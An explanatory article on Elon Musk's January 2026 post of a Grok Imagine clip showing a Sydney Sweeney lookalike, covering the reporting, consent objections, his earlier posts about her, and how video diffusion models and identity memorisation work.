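# Elon Musk's Grok Imagine video with Sydney Sweeney's likeness

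## What Musk posted on 28 January 2026

On 28 January 2026, Elon Musk shared a short video on X, the social network he owns, to promote an upgrade to Grok Imagine, his company's video generator. An AI model generated the whole clip, including the sound. In it, a woman who closely resembles the American actress Sydney Sweeney asks a man aboard a spaceship whether Grok's videos now last ten seconds and have better audio, and he says they do. Sweeney's name did not appear in the prompt for the clip or in Musk's post, and none of the outlets that covered it reported that she had agreed to appear.

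Sweeney is one of the leads of the 2025 film *The Housemaid*. She also starred in American Eagle's 2025 jeans campaign, whose slogan punned on "jeans" and "genes" and drew complaints of racial insensitivity (The Express Tribune, *Sydney Sweeney’s controversial jeans ad prompts reaction from Elon Musk*, 2025). Six weeks before he posted the clip, Musk joked on X about her breasts in reply to footage of her at the film's premiere (Kraayvanger, *Elon Musk under fire for ‘weird’ comments about Sydney Sweeney’s breasts*).

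In January 2026, Musk's AI company, xAI, owned X, formerly Twitter (The New York Times, 2026). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, has since taken over xAI. xAI also makes Grok, a chatbot that people can use inside X, and Grok Imagine is the part of Grok that makes pictures and short videos. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, version 1.0 of the tool works from text plus an optional image or video, and its clips can contain dialogue, sound effects and music. Musk was therefore advertising his company's product to his followers on a network the company also owned, without an advertising agency or broadcaster that might have asked about the actress.

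A *prompt* is the written instruction a user gives to a generator. A *likeness* is a depiction by which people can recognise a particular real person. It can be a photograph or a computer-made face, with or without a name attached. A *deepfake* is AI-made or AI-altered media that shows a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. If the woman in the clip is recognisably Sweeney, the clip is a deepfake in this sense, because Sweeney never delivered those lines. Some people use the word only for media made to deceive. The clip fits that narrower usage badly, because its characters talk about Grok's videos throughout and Musk's caption is also about them.

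### The clip, its maker and the prompt

ComingSoon's *Elon Musk Posts AI Sydney Sweeney Video Amid Comment Controversy* gives the fullest description. The scene takes place inside a spacecraft, with electronic beeps and a steady mechanical hum in the background. The woman opens with "So let me get this straight" and then repeats the news about length and sound back to the man as a question. He answers "Yeah, pretty much" and asks whether she likes it. PinkNews' *Elon Musk announces new Grok horrors after child sexual images scandal* adds that the video ends with her nodding and looking down his body.

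Musk captioned the video "Grok video is now 10 seconds and the audio is greatly improved," which turns the woman's question into a statement almost word for word. Comic Sands' *Elon Musk Shares Bizarre AI Video Of Sydney Sweeney* also noted the similarity.

Alex Patrascu, an X user whom PinkNews describes as an AI graphic designer, made the video with Grok Imagine. According to Comic Sands, it was already on X when Musk picked it up. None of the coverage mentions a commission from xAI or any other tie between Patrascu and the company, so the scene appears to have been his own idea. The clip reached a mass audience because Musk selected it from a very large number. When xAI launched version 1.0 a few days later, it said users had made about 1.245 billion videos in the previous thirty days, TechSpot reported. Most of those would have been useless as advertising, but the characters in this one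 recite the product news, which alone made it an obvious pick.

Patrascu also published the prompt. According to ComingSoon, it called for a live-action look, handheld camera movement, dramatic lighting and sound effects, and did not contain Sweeney's name. ComingSoon paraphrases the prompt and leaves out whatever Patrascu wrote about the woman. A prompt can considerably limit who the result might resemble without naming anyone, by specifying hair, age or build or alluding to a role, so the reporting does not show that the prompt was neutral about Sweeney's appearance.

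Patrascu may have supplied an image as well as a text prompt. xAI's *Grok Imagine API* (2026) explains that Grok Imagine can animate a still picture as well as work from text. Starting from a photograph of Sweeney would explain the resemblance even if the prompt didn't name her. First Curiosity's *Elon Musk Reignites Sydney Sweeney Controversy With AI Lookalike Video* attributes the clip to the text-to-video option, which would rule out a photograph, but it gives no basis for this. The claim may be only an inference from the existence of a prompt.

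### Where the accounts agree and differ

Most of the coverage came from entertainment sites, which probably all worked from the same two or three public posts, so agreement among five outlets is weaker evidence than five separate inquiries would be. The remaining account, We Got This Covered's *Elon Musk’s odd obsession with Sydney Sweeney just got even stranger*, relies in part on a report by Unilad, a British entertainment publisher.

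| Outlet | Maker of the clip | Sweeney's name in the prompt | The woman's voice | The man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ComingSoon | Alex Patrascu | Absent | No comparison | An AI-created character |
| PinkNews | Alex Patrascu | Not discussed | Nothing like Sweeney's | An AI-generated co-star |
| Comic Sands | "Another user" | Absent | Sweeney's | Not discussed |
| We Got This Covered | Not discussed | Absent | Sweeney's, citing Unilad | Regé-Jean Page |
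| First Curiosity | Not discussed | Absent | No comparison | Not discussed |

The caption is among the best-established details of the story. ComingSoon, PinkNews and Comic Sands quote it identically, and any reader with an X account could have caught a misquotation. The date is nearly as well established, since ComingSoon puts the post on a Wednesday morning and PinkNews covered it on Thursday 29 January. Two outlets name Patrascu as the author, a third outlet's account is consistent with that, and nobody suggests anyone else. Four outlets say that the prompt did not name Sweeney, but only ComingSoon describes what it did contain.

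All five writers think the woman looks like Sweeney, though First Curiosity is the most careful and calls her "very similar" to the actress. They judged by looking at her face, since none mentions a face-recognition test or any other measurement, and nothing in the reported caption, prompt or dialogue identifies her. Relying on appearance is less of a weakness when deciding whether the clip contains a likeness, because that depends on whether people recognise someone, as these writers did.

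The outlets disagree about the voice. PinkNews writes that the character "sounds nothing like the real actress", while Comic Sands and We Got This Covered both say that Musk used Sweeney's voice. PinkNews is probably right, because it is the only outlet that compares the two voices, and its writer is unlikely to have done so without listening to the clip. The other two mention the voice together with the face and may mean only that the lookalike talks. The difference matters because a copied voice would be a second imitation of Sweeney, but settling it would require comparing the clip with a recording of her.

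The identification of the man as Regé-Jean Page, an actor from the television series *Bridgerton*, is much less certain. It appears only in We Got This Covered, in a single unsourced sentence. ComingSoon and PinkNews both mention the man but do not name him. If the identification is correct, the clip used the likenesses of two working actors and nearly everyone noticed only one, which is possible because so much of the coverage was about Musk and Sweeney.

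The same article reports that the clip had over 48 million views. It credits Unilad for the sentence about Sweeney's face and voice but gives no source for the view count or for Page. The number is not implausible, since We Got This Covered gives Musk 230 million followers, or roughly five for every view. But the article does not say when the views were counted, or whether they were plays of the video or appearances of the post on people's screens, which can be far more numerous. The evidence supports only "tens of millions of views, by one outlet's count."

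We Got This Covered's headline says Sweeney never approved the video, but the article itself reports only "no sign" that Musk obtained her agreement. The article's wording is safer because a private agreement might leave no public trace, although a company that had paid for a film star's endorsement would normally want to publicize it.

### An upgrade that was already public

Musk had already announced ten-second videos before the post that PinkNews presented as their announcement. Business Today's *Grok AI to now generate 10 second videos with better audio* (2026), published on 22 January, quotes him telling followers that Grok Imagine "now does 10 second videos" with much better audio. He was reposting a message from another user, who added that the full rollout was still to come and that people could not yet choose a clip's length.

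Akbar (2026), in *Grok Imagine Upgraded 10-Second Videos with Advanced Audio*, gives both 27 and 28 January as the date of the upgrade to ten-second clips. The article puts the previous limit at five seconds, whereas Burga (2025), in *Musk's Grok to Generate AI Videos, Including Explicit Content*, reported six-second clips when xAI first announced the feature in July 2025. On 28 January, xAI also opened the model to outside developers through an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to it. The formal launch of version 1.0, with clips of up to ten seconds at up to 720p, followed in early February. A staggered release would explain most of the conflict over dates, and Akbar mentions users who received ten-second clips at random before any announcement.

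The news in Musk's caption was at least six days old when he posted it on 28 January. He added a demonstration in which a film star's lookalike delivered the message. Readers could follow the product news without learning about the lookalike. Akbar's article reports Musk's statement about length and audio, explains how to use the tool and has a passage on the controversies around Grok, but it doesn't mention Sweeney.

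### Responses from the people involved

First Curiosity wrote shortly after the post that X had not explained how Grok Imagine protects people's likenesses. xAI's announcement of the developer interface, dated the same day as Musk's post, covers speed, price, rankings and editing features but not the depiction of real people. A sales page is an unlikely place for rules on that subject, so their absence is little evidence that xAI had none. The timing was awkward because regulators in several countries were already investigating how users had made Grok undress real people in photographs.

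A limited search of material up to December 2026 found no later comment on the clip from Sweeney, her representatives, Patrascu or xAI, and none from Musk beyond his caption. The search could easily have missed a reply deep in a thread on X or a passing remark in an interview. The lack of a statement also doesn't show what Sweeney thought of the video or why Musk chose it.

Musk has continued to promote Grok's films. He promised an epic to rival Christopher Nolan's film of the *Odyssey*, and the first instalment of the AI-made version, seven minutes long, came out in October 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*, judged that it fell well short of the promise.

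## Musk's earlier posts about Sweeney and the objections to the video

Musk posted about Sweeney at least four times in the year before he shared the January clip. Two were jokes about breasts, one was a political meme, and one was another Grok video with a figure resembling her. Several journalists cited these earlier posts when they criticised the January clip, although the posts had annoyed people for different reasons.

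### Musk's posts in 2025

In mid-February 2025, Musk, then leading President Trump's cost-cutting Department of Government Efficiency, shared a meme of Sweeney looking up admiringly. The caption presented her as watching Trump cut federal programs without worrying, because she doesn't belong to the "Parasite Class." MEAWW's *Elon Musk sparks outrage with Sydney Sweeney meme* (2025) quoted five hostile users. Three objected to the word "parasite," and two of them complained that Musk was happy to take government money himself. Another asked what his department had achieved, and one asked sarcastically whether the choice of a blonde woman was a coincidence. None of them asked whether Sweeney minded appearing in a joke about spending cuts, perhaps because users often put film stars' faces on memes.

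On the 31 October episode of All-In, a podcast about technology and politics, Musk discussed why X had been showing so much Sweeney content (All-In, 2025). In Speak AI's machine transcript, *Elon Musk*, one of the hosts complains of seeing her dress on X all day. Musk said the recommendation software had been sending users far too much of any subject they had liked or replied to, and illustrated this with a joke about people who showed an interest in Sweeney's breasts. Kraayvanger also describes, without giving a date, a video call on which Musk took off a jumper and told five laughing men that if they thought Sweeney's chest was great, they should see his.

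On the weekend of 8 and 9 November 2025, Musk posted two short videos from Grok Imagine. In the first, an animated woman on a rainy street says "I will always love you." In the second, a likeness of Sweeney says "You are so cringe." Mahavadi, in *Grok Imagine Sparks Debate Over AI’s Emotional Depth*, times the first post at 4:20 a.m. Eastern and the second 24 minutes later. The exact day is uncertain. BitDegree's *Elon Musk Sparks Debate with AI Video Made by Grok Imagine* dates the posts to Sunday, 9 November, but The A.V. Club's *Joyce Carol Oates ethers Elon Musk on his own platform* fits Saturday slightly better, because it seems to place the rainy-street video before an argument Musk had over the weekend.

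The November clip had much of what people disliked in January. Musk had shared a video from his own company's tool, the woman was recognisably Sweeney, and neither Mahavadi nor BitDegree mentions her permission. Both say the voice was nothing like hers. But the users they quote mocked the rainy-street video, which one called "the most divorced post of all time," and none complained about Sweeney's consent. The novelist Joyce Carol Oates, the best-known person to criticise Musk that weekend, wrote about his apparent indifference to nature, books and friends. By late January, Musk had publicly joked about Sweeney's body, and the undressing scandal had made Grok's treatment of real people international news. Those two developments probably explain much of the change in reaction.

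Musk's best-known earlier post about Sweeney followed the Los Angeles premiere of *The Housemaid* on 15 December, which she attended in a low-cut white gown. The entertainment magazine *Variety* posted a video of her on X, and Musk replied the next day with the words "Can't be easy" and a four-panel still. The still paired large-breasted women, under the words "What it looks like," with images of back pain, under the words "How it feels." The Express Tribune's *Elon Musk draws criticism over remarks about Sydney Sweeney after film premiere* (2025) reproduces the post with its date.

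Outlets described the format differently. Comic Sands called it an AI video, and TVOvermind's *Elon Musk’s “Weird” Comment About Sydney Sweeney’s Chest Sparks Online Frenzy* called it a two-panel gif. The others described a still. ComingSoon counted four panels, which fits the collage with two women in Complex's *Elon Musk Comments on Sydney Sweeney's Bust Size* (2025). The Express Tribune and Cooper's *People shocked as Elon Musk makes strange comment about Sydney Sweeney’s boobs* (2025) both attributed the picture to AI, but neither named the tool.

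In many of the replies that journalists quoted, users told Musk to get back to his rockets or pointed out that he was 54 and Sweeney 28. Others joked along with him. TVOvermind mentions an AI-generated clip, shared in response to Musk, in which Sweeney sprints away from the premiere and turns a cartwheel on a rooftop. So people on X were already sharing synthetic videos of her six weeks before the January post. When The Express Tribune published its article, Musk had not addressed the criticism, and the paper had contacted Sweeney's representatives. It noted that she had told *Vanity Fair* earlier that month that speculation about her appearance was frustrating.

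Two days after the back-pain picture, Musk posted a meme of Sweeney in reply to a user's post about gaming. According to Kraayvanger, the caption predicted a contest for the "most double-stacked equipment" and ended with a laughing emoji.

### Who objected to the January clip

The articles about the January clip do not name any critics of it in their text. The objections come from the journalists themselves, from people they describe only as "critics" or "users," and from one anonymous account on X. Comic Sands and We Got This Covered quote Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and PinkNews quotes Henna Virkkunen of the European Commission. Both officials were talking about sexualised images that people had made with Grok, not about the Sweeney clip.

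| Objection | Who made it | Possible reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sweeney is not known to have consented | Journalists at We Got This Covered and First Curiosity | The prompt did not name her |
| Musk used her identity to promote a product | Journalists at We Got This Covered and Comic Sands | It was a technical demonstration |
| He had a history of remarks about her body | Journalists at We Got This Covered and Comic Sands; unnamed critics in First Curiosity | Someone else made the clip |
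| He posted it during the undressing scandal | A journalist at PinkNews; unnamed critics in First Curiosity | The clip is not sexual |
| Users were eager to make their own clips of her | A journalist at PinkNews and one anonymous X user | Musk did not ask them to |

First Curiosity is the only one of the five outlets to report any defence of Musk. It describes his post as a presentation of new technology and says supporters, also unnamed, saw him as "simply pushing boundaries." The other replies in the table follow from the reported facts, but the articles quote no one making them.

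### If the resemblance was an accident

If Patrascu wanted an unspecified woman in a spaceship and Grok happened to give her Sweeney's face, he did little wrong in making the clip, although he still chose to publish it. Musk's position is different because the video was already on X when he shared it, so he could see what the woman looked like.

Musk almost certainly recognised Sweeney. He had replied to a video of her in December, posted a meme of her two days later and shared a Grok video of her in November. Writers at five outlets noticed the resemblance, although the caption did not identify her. If Musk missed it, he could have learned of it from the replies, where PinkNews found many users discussing Sweeney. None of the five outlets reports that he removed the video or added a note about her.

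So the objection about consent still applies to Musk, even if it no longer applies to Patrascu's making of the clip. An actress who happened to look like Sweeney would have a strong interest in being able to work with her own face, but there is no such person behind the woman in the spaceship. This weakens a possible defence that nobody owns a type of face and that a film-maker can cast a lookalike. Patrascu could also have run the prompt again, and Musk could have picked another clip, with almost no effort. The objection would be much weaker if only a few viewers had noticed a passing likeness, because it would be excessive to ask for permission every time a generated face reminds somebody of an actress.

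This objection has little factual support, because none of the five articles says that its writer asked Sweeney's representatives about the January clip.

The complaint about promotion depends even less on how Sweeney's face got into the video. Musk's caption advertises two improvements to his company's product, though whether US law forbids this kind of promotion is a separate question. The post is still an advertisement even if it is also a technical demonstration, because a demonstration is the obvious way to advertise a video generator. Musk also didn't need this clip, because Business Today had reported the news six days earlier and any ten-second clip with sound would have demonstrated the improvements.

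Musk has a better defence if he picked the clip for its dialogue and cared little about whom the woman resembled, because being careless about Sweeney's identity is less bad than setting out to exploit it. The result for her would be much the same, though. Sweeney can sell the use of her likeness, as she does in advertisements for companies such as American Eagle, and Musk got it for nothing.

Musk's history with Sweeney is more useful as evidence about him than as a separate objection to the clip. Only some of the posts in what We Got This Covered calls a "pattern of strange behavior" fit the complaint about her body. The February meme was about federal spending, and the figure in the November clip only calls someone cringe. The remarks about breasts are in the two December posts, the podcast joke and the undated video call. The problems with consent and promotion would have been the same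 if Musk had used a lookalike of an actor he had never mentioned. But the history gives readers reason to doubt that he overlooked the resemblance. It also gives Sweeney reason to find the clip more unwelcome than if it came from a company that had never joked about her. Patrascu's authorship doesn't answer either point, because Musk chose to share all of these posts himself.

Another objection concerns the video's timing. On 6 January, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) reported that governments around the world were protesting about Grok's sexualised pictures of women and children. Musk posted the Sweeney clip about three weeks later. The clip is mild by comparison. Two characters talk about software, and at the end the woman looks the man up and down. Treating it as the same kind of offence would trivialise what happened to the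 people in those pictures. But in both cases Grok put a real person into a scene without their agreement, and Musk had good reason to be careful about that while regulators were investigating his company.

Musk showed little sign of wanting to be careful. PinkNews reports that in the same week he posted a beach scene from the trailer for the video game *Grand Theft Auto VI* beside an AI-altered version in which everyone wears traditional Islamic dress. He wrote, "It's so hard to get the moderation just right."

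An accidental resemblance would make the timing worse in one respect. When a user asks for Sweeney, the user has chosen to depict her, and a filter could check the request for her name. If Grok produces her face without being asked, she can appear in a video that nobody intended to be about her. Musk would then have advertised the tool with an example of this fault two weeks after X announced new restrictions on sexualised images of real people.

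PinkNews also objected to the replies to the post, where many users were delighted that they could now make clips of Sweeney. "Gooners gonna have a field day with it," one wrote, using a slang word for heavy users of pornography. Musk isn't responsible for every reply he gets, and the clip itself doesn't invite anyone to make pornography, but the reaction was easy to predict. Coinlive's *Elon Musk’s AI Video Tool Faces Backlash Over Taylor Swift Deepfakes*, a secondhand account, lists Sweeney among the celebrities whom Grok Imagine had shown in sexually explicit material in 2025.

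Ms. Magazine's *The Grok Generation* (2026), which discusses deepfakes and consent generally, argues that these tools "generate norms" as well as images, because social media platforms shape what users find funny and acceptable. If so, an example from the owner of X probably matters more than one from an ordinary user. It is harder to say whether this clip led to fakes that people wouldn't have made anyway, because synthetic videos of Sweeney were already circulating. Patrascu's intentions matter little here, because the users reacted to a face they recognised and he had published a prompt they could copy.

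### How widespread the anger was

The coverage shows that some entertainment journalists and some X users disliked the January clip, but it doesn't establish wide public anger. First Curiosity writes of an "internet firestorm" without quoting any user. Comic Sands says that "people" found the video disturbing, that some responded with their own videos, and that others complained about the cost of AI. The one reply that PinkNews quotes is a joke about pornography. We Got This Covered gives a view count, which includes both people who liked the clip and people who hated it.

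Journalists quoted more replies in December, but still only a handful. Kraayvanger reported a "barrage of criticism" and quoted four hostile replies to the back-pain picture, and Cooper quoted three. The reply "She's 30 years younger than you. Weird" appears in both Kraayvanger's article and TVOvermind's, and both headlines have "weird" in quotation marks. Complex called the reactions mixed. None of these outlets counted the replies or compared the number of hostile and friendly ones, so their articles don't show whether a few dozen users were annoyed or many thousands. The only hostile post with a reported view count was about federal assistance. It dates from February, when MEAWW found that it had passed a million views.

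PolitiFact, a US fact-checking organisation, counted X posts about the July 2025 dispute over Sweeney's jeans advertisement, and the results gave a very different picture from the headlines. It included English-language posts that had more than 1,000 views, mentioned her by name and gave an opinion on the campaign. Fifty-eight posts, with 87.1 million views in total, supported the advertisement or attacked its critics. Only four, with 11 million views, criticised it. Republican politicians and commentators had amplified the supportive side, and X's users are not a representative sample of the public, so the same ratio may not apply to Musk's clip. No comparable count of reactions to the clip has turned up.

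Musk's explanation on the podcast suggests another way to overestimate the anger. If X shows people more of whatever they click on, a journalist who opens several angry posts about Sweeney may soon see many more of them than other users do. Musk said in October that the company had mostly fixed the problem.

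## How Grok Imagine makes a ten-second video with sound

Grok Imagine, which made the clip Musk shared, uses a *text-to-video model*, a neural network that turns a prompt into video. According to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*, xAI disclosed nothing about the technology behind version 1.0 or how it built the model. But most video models with published designs follow roughly the same steps, and Grok Imagine probably does too. xAI's later remarks about version 1.5 add a few details.

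### From a prompt to moving pictures

Software splits the prompt into words or parts of words. A text encoder, a network trained on large amounts of writing, converts each piece into a long list of numbers. The numbers depend on the surrounding words, so "light" gets different values in "a light jacket" and "a red light." Many services have a chatbot expand a short prompt before encoding it, so the text a user publishes may differ from what the video model received.

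Generating every pixel directly would take a great deal of computation, because ten seconds of 720p video (1,280 by 720 pixels) at 24 frames a second contains about 221 million pixels, each with three colour values. Developers therefore train another network to compress videos into a much smaller grid of numbers and to rebuild them from it. The video model works on this grid, which starts out filled with random numbers, or *noise*.

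To teach a model to turn noise into video, engineers add noise to real clips and train the model to work out what they added. One common version of the method uses this mixture:

x_t = (1 − t)x + tε

Here x is a compressed real clip, ε is noise, and t runs from 0 (the clean clip) to 1 (noise alone). The model receives the mixture, t and the clip's encoded caption, and learns to predict the difference ε − x. To make a new video, the software starts with pure noise at t = 1 and subtracts a small fraction of the predicted difference. It repeats this, often dozens of times, until t reaches 0. The early steps mostly settle the layout of the scene, and the later ones add detail such as skin and fabric.

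Engineers call this kind of method *diffusion*. At each step, the software often makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This makes the video follow the prompt more closely but makes the outputs less varied. Some other models generate a video piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a sentence, and xAI hasn't said which approach version 1.0 used.

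Most models produce all the compressed frames together to keep faces from flickering. A mechanism called *attention* compares each patch of the grid with the others and adjusts it based on the most relevant ones. This lets a patch showing a woman's eye in the first second influence the patches showing it in the ninth. After the last step, the decoder half of the compression network turns the grid back into full-size frames.

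If the user supplies a picture, the model can use it as the opening frame and generate the frames that follow. Version 1.5 of Grok Imagine began this way. The Decoder's *xAI updates Grok Imagine to 1.5 with image-to-video generation at 720p resolution* describes a model that animates one still image, using the user's text to set the camera movement, pacing and atmosphere. xAI later added video from text alone. Its *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026) explains that this feature "pairs our image generation with image-to-video."

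Version 1.5 apparently turns a text prompt into a still picture and then animates it, so the picture would largely determine a character's face. xAI hasn't said whether the January model did the same, so it is unclear whether a picture generator or the video model itself created the face of the woman in Musk's clip.

### Adding speech and sound effects

To add sound, developers can either give the finished silent video to a separate audio model or have one model generate pictures and sound together. In the second case, the model removes noise from the frames and a compressed soundtrack at the same time, comparing the two as it does so. This makes it easier to match a slamming door with its bang.

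Grok Imagine seems to use the second method. In January, xAI advertised "native" generation of video and audio, which hints at this method but is vague. xAI's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) says more specifically that version 1.5 produces effects, background sound and dialogue "in the same pass."

Speech is harder than most sound effects because viewers easily notice when lips and words don't match, such as when a character's lips don't close for a *b*, *m* or *p*. When xAI launched version 1.0 in February, it posted two clips to demonstrate the improved audio, but TechSpot (2026) found that they still had lip-syncing problems. In June, xAI described speech in version 1.5 as clearer and better synchronised.

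On 31 July, xAI also introduced voice references, which let users supply a voice and keep it the same from scene to scene. xAI did not mention this feature in its January announcement, so Patrascu probably had to use whatever voice the model generated for his character. That would explain why PinkNews thought she sounded nothing like Sweeney.

### Why longer clips are difficult

At 24 frames a second, a six-second clip has 144 frames and a ten-second clip has 240. If a model compares every frame with every other frame, the shorter clip needs 10,296 comparisons (144 × 143 ÷ 2) and the longer one needs 28,680. The longer clip is 1.67 times as long but needs about 2.8 times as many comparisons. A seven-minute film generated all at once would need almost 1,800 times as many as the ten-second clip.

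Real systems avoid some of this cost by compressing frames. If the compressor merges every four frames into one, the ten-second clip shrinks to 60 units and needs only about a sixteenth as many comparisons. But the six-second clip shrinks in the same proportion, so the longer clip still needs about 2.8 times as many. (Models compare patches of frames instead of whole frames, which makes all these totals much larger without changing the ratio much.)

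Developers can slow the growth in computation by skipping some comparisons. A model might compare each frame only with those from the surrounding second or two. The computation then rises roughly in proportion to the clip's length, but the model never compares the first second directly with the last, so a face or a room can gradually change. Even in a model that makes every comparison, other parts of the computation grow only in proportion to length. A ten-second clip therefore probably takes between 1.7 and 2.8 times as much computation as a six-second one.

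Quality can also decline within a single clip. Oliver Campbell, who works for the games company Capcom, used version 1.0 to put a cartoon character into a fast, realistic scene. He wrote in a post reproduced by TechSpot that the result "gets very messy at 10 seconds." This was one user's test of a demanding scene. Two people talking in a spaceship are much easier to generate, because little moves and the background stays the same.

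Users can make longer videos by joining clips. Dogan Ural, xAI's "creative ambassador", made a 50-second film in which an android wakes up, flies over a landscape and plays the cello to a large audience. Users usually start each new clip from the last frame of the previous one. If a character has left the shot by that frame, they may look different when they return.

Version 1.0 could make videos longer than the ten seconds allowed on X. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* lists a limit of ten seconds for chatbot users and 15 for outside developers, who paid $4.20 per minute of video, or 70 cents for ten seconds. xAI probably kept clips on X shorter to reduce costs and waiting time, since many people there used the tool for free.

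### From six seconds to version 1.5

When xAI announced Grok Imagine in July 2025, some employees and subscribers already had access. Burga reported that a wider release would follow in October.

| Date | Release | What it offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | First announcement | Six-second clips with sound |
| October 2025 | Version 0.9 | An interim version, before the increase in length |
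| Late January 2026 | Upgrade on X and access for developers | Ten-second clips and better audio |
| 2 February 2026 | Version 1.0 | Ten-second clips at up to 720p |
| June 2026 | Version 1.5 | Better motion and speech, starting from a picture |
| 31 July 2026 | Version 1.5 with references | Text-only prompts, up to 1080p, reference pictures and voices |

xAI also promised that version 1.0 would follow prompts much more closely, including later instructions to change a scene, according to eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies* (2026).

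xAI's launch post reported 1.245 billion videos in 30 days, or about 480 every second. The figure doesn't show how many people used the tool or how many of the clips anyone watched. Such a large number of videos helps explain why a few extra seconds per clip matter to xAI. If every clip had lasted six seconds and xAI had charged the developers' price, the month's bill would have been about $520 million. xAI's own costs were presumably far lower, but they would still rise considerably with longer clips.

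In March 2026, OpenAI decided to discontinue Sora, a rival video generator. Musk responded that xAI was "doubling down" and that its next release would be "epic," according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). That release was version 1.5, which xAI first offered to developers as a preview. Cloudflare's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5 Preview* lists options to generate, edit and extend videos, which can apparently be up to 15 seconds long.

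Version 1.5 left preview on 16 June, and xAI added a faster variant to its apps. xAI said this variant could make a six-second 720p clip in about 25 seconds, down from more than 40. The update on 31 July let users combine up to seven reference pictures, such as one of a person and one of a room, and change the action while keeping the person and room the same.

### How it ranked against other generators

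Grok Imagine did very well in independent rankings when version 1.0 came out. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks people to choose the better of two videos without telling them which models made them. On 28 January 2026, the day Musk posted the Sweeney clip, Grok Imagine ranked first for videos made from text. xAI published this result in a table that included only four rivals, those in fourth, fifth, ninth and twelfth place. *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator* confirms the ranking and reports that Grok also led for videos made from pictures. Its publisher discloses that the AI entrepreneur Andrew Ng has invested in Artificial Analysis.

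LM Arena, another site where people vote on AI output, had a closer result around the same time. Grok came first for videos made from pictures, with 1,400 points to 1,395 for Google's Veo 3.1. For videos made from text, it came fourth with 1,362, while Veo had 1,371 and OpenAI's Sora 2 Pro had 1,369. The points are Elo ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another. Veo's nine-point lead over Grok means that viewers would prefer Veo's video about 51% of the time.

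Grok Imagine was among the best video generators in early 2026, though it wasn't clearly better than Veo. It was cheap for its quality, since Veo 3.1 cost $12 a minute and Sora 2 Pro $30. It was not especially fast. Artificial Analysis measured an average wait of 110 seconds per video, compared with 39 seconds for the fastest rival named and 448 for Sora 2 Pro.

These results are for the older model. In its June and July announcements, xAI compared version 1.5 only with its own earlier work.

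### The seven-minute *Odyssey*

The largest public test of Grok Imagine so far is Musk's AI-made *Odyssey*. In July 2026, he promised a full-length film by the end of the year. On 23 October, the Grok Imagine account posted the first episode, crediting director Dev Walker and Wonder Studios, and invited viewers to ask for a walkthrough of the production (EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026)).

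*Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée* (Loupia, 2026) explains that Walker and the studio edited the episode together from footage made with Grok Imagine. The article gives the length of the tool's clips as 15 seconds, so seven minutes would take at least 28 clips, and probably many more, because editors trim shots and throw away failed attempts.

Quiroz-Gutierrez described jarring transitions between scenes, plastic-looking characters and modern English dialogue. Most of the complaints the article cites came from X users, and none came from professional film critics. The complaint most clearly connected with the limit on clip length came from a user who thought the hard cuts made it obvious where one prompt ended and another began. Ordinary films also cut every few seconds, but a film crew has the same actors and set on both sides of the cut. Reference pictures should help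 keep characters and settings consistent between clips, and xAI had offered them for almost three months by then.

The plastic-looking characters are a separate weakness, since a model can get skin wrong in a single frame. A user mocked the English dialogue because Musk had promised a "historically accurate" version, but the film-makers chose the language, so a better video model wouldn't have changed it. Some viewers called the episode a good step forward for AI video.

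### The tool since then

Version 1.5 appears to be xAI's newest numbered video model as of early December 2026, though the company has kept changing the software around it. In August, xAI released a new picture generator with more precise editing and better lettering, according to iClarified's *xAI Launches 'Imagine Image 2.0' With Advanced Editing Tools for Grok* (2026). Basenor's *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) reports that in September xAI brought an "agent" version of the video tool, built on that picture generator, to the web and phones. This article is a weak source because it is a vendor's blog post, but its description fits xAI's earlier remark about pairing picture generation with animation.

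In November, SpaceX laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok Imagine, most of the team, according to people familiar with the situation cited in The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. TMTPost's *报道称SpaceX裁撤Grok Imagine视频团队约60名员工，仅留少数人员维持产品*, a Chinese summary dated 13 November, adds that a few employees stayed to keep the tool running while the company moved resources to coding tools and a product called Grok Bot. The next day, the Grok Imagine team announced that people could make pictures and videos inside the main Grok assistant, according to TecStudio's *Grok reúne criação de imagens e vídeos no mesmo assistente* (2026).

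## How a model can show an actress the prompt does not name

According to ComingSoon, the prompt Patrascu published did not name Sweeney, yet all five journalists who described the clip thought the woman looked like her. Image and video generators can learn famous people's faces during training, and researchers have generated some of those faces with prompts that named nobody. Patrascu may instead have uploaded a photograph.

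### Learned faces

Developers train a generator on captioned pictures. When many pictures show the same actress, the model makes smaller errors if it can reproduce her features, so it gradually learns a version of her face. *Identity memorisation* is a model's ability to reproduce a real person's face that it learned in training. *GenEAva* (2025) treats it as a special case of memorisation, which also includes copying whole training pictures. A model that has memorised a face can show it with a new expression or in a new scene, such as a spaceship, without copying any one photograph.

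The captions link the face to words, usually most strongly to the person's name but also to other words that appear with it. *Morphological Addressing of Identity Basins in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Fraser, 2026) uses Marilyn Monroe as an example. Captions of her photographs often mention platinum blonde hair, a beauty mark or 1950s glamour. Each phrase also fits many other women, but together they point to Monroe even without her name.

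eWeek's *From Taylor to Scarlett* reported that prompts naming celebrities produced recognisable results in August 2025, so Grok Imagine had evidently learned some of their faces by then. This does not explain how the tool produced Sydney Sweeney's likeness in the January clip, because that prompt did not name her.

### Measuring resemblance

People often disagree about whether two faces look alike, so researchers usually measure resemblance with face-recognition software. The network ArcFace, for example, turns a picture of a face into a *face embedding*, a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it to produce similar lists for photographs of the same person and dissimilar lists for different people.

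Researchers treat each list as an arrow and scale it to length 1. To compare two faces, they multiply the lists number by number and add up the results. The total is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The total for two photographs of one person is rarely 1, because lighting, age and expression affect the numbers, so researchers choose a threshold above which they call two faces a match.

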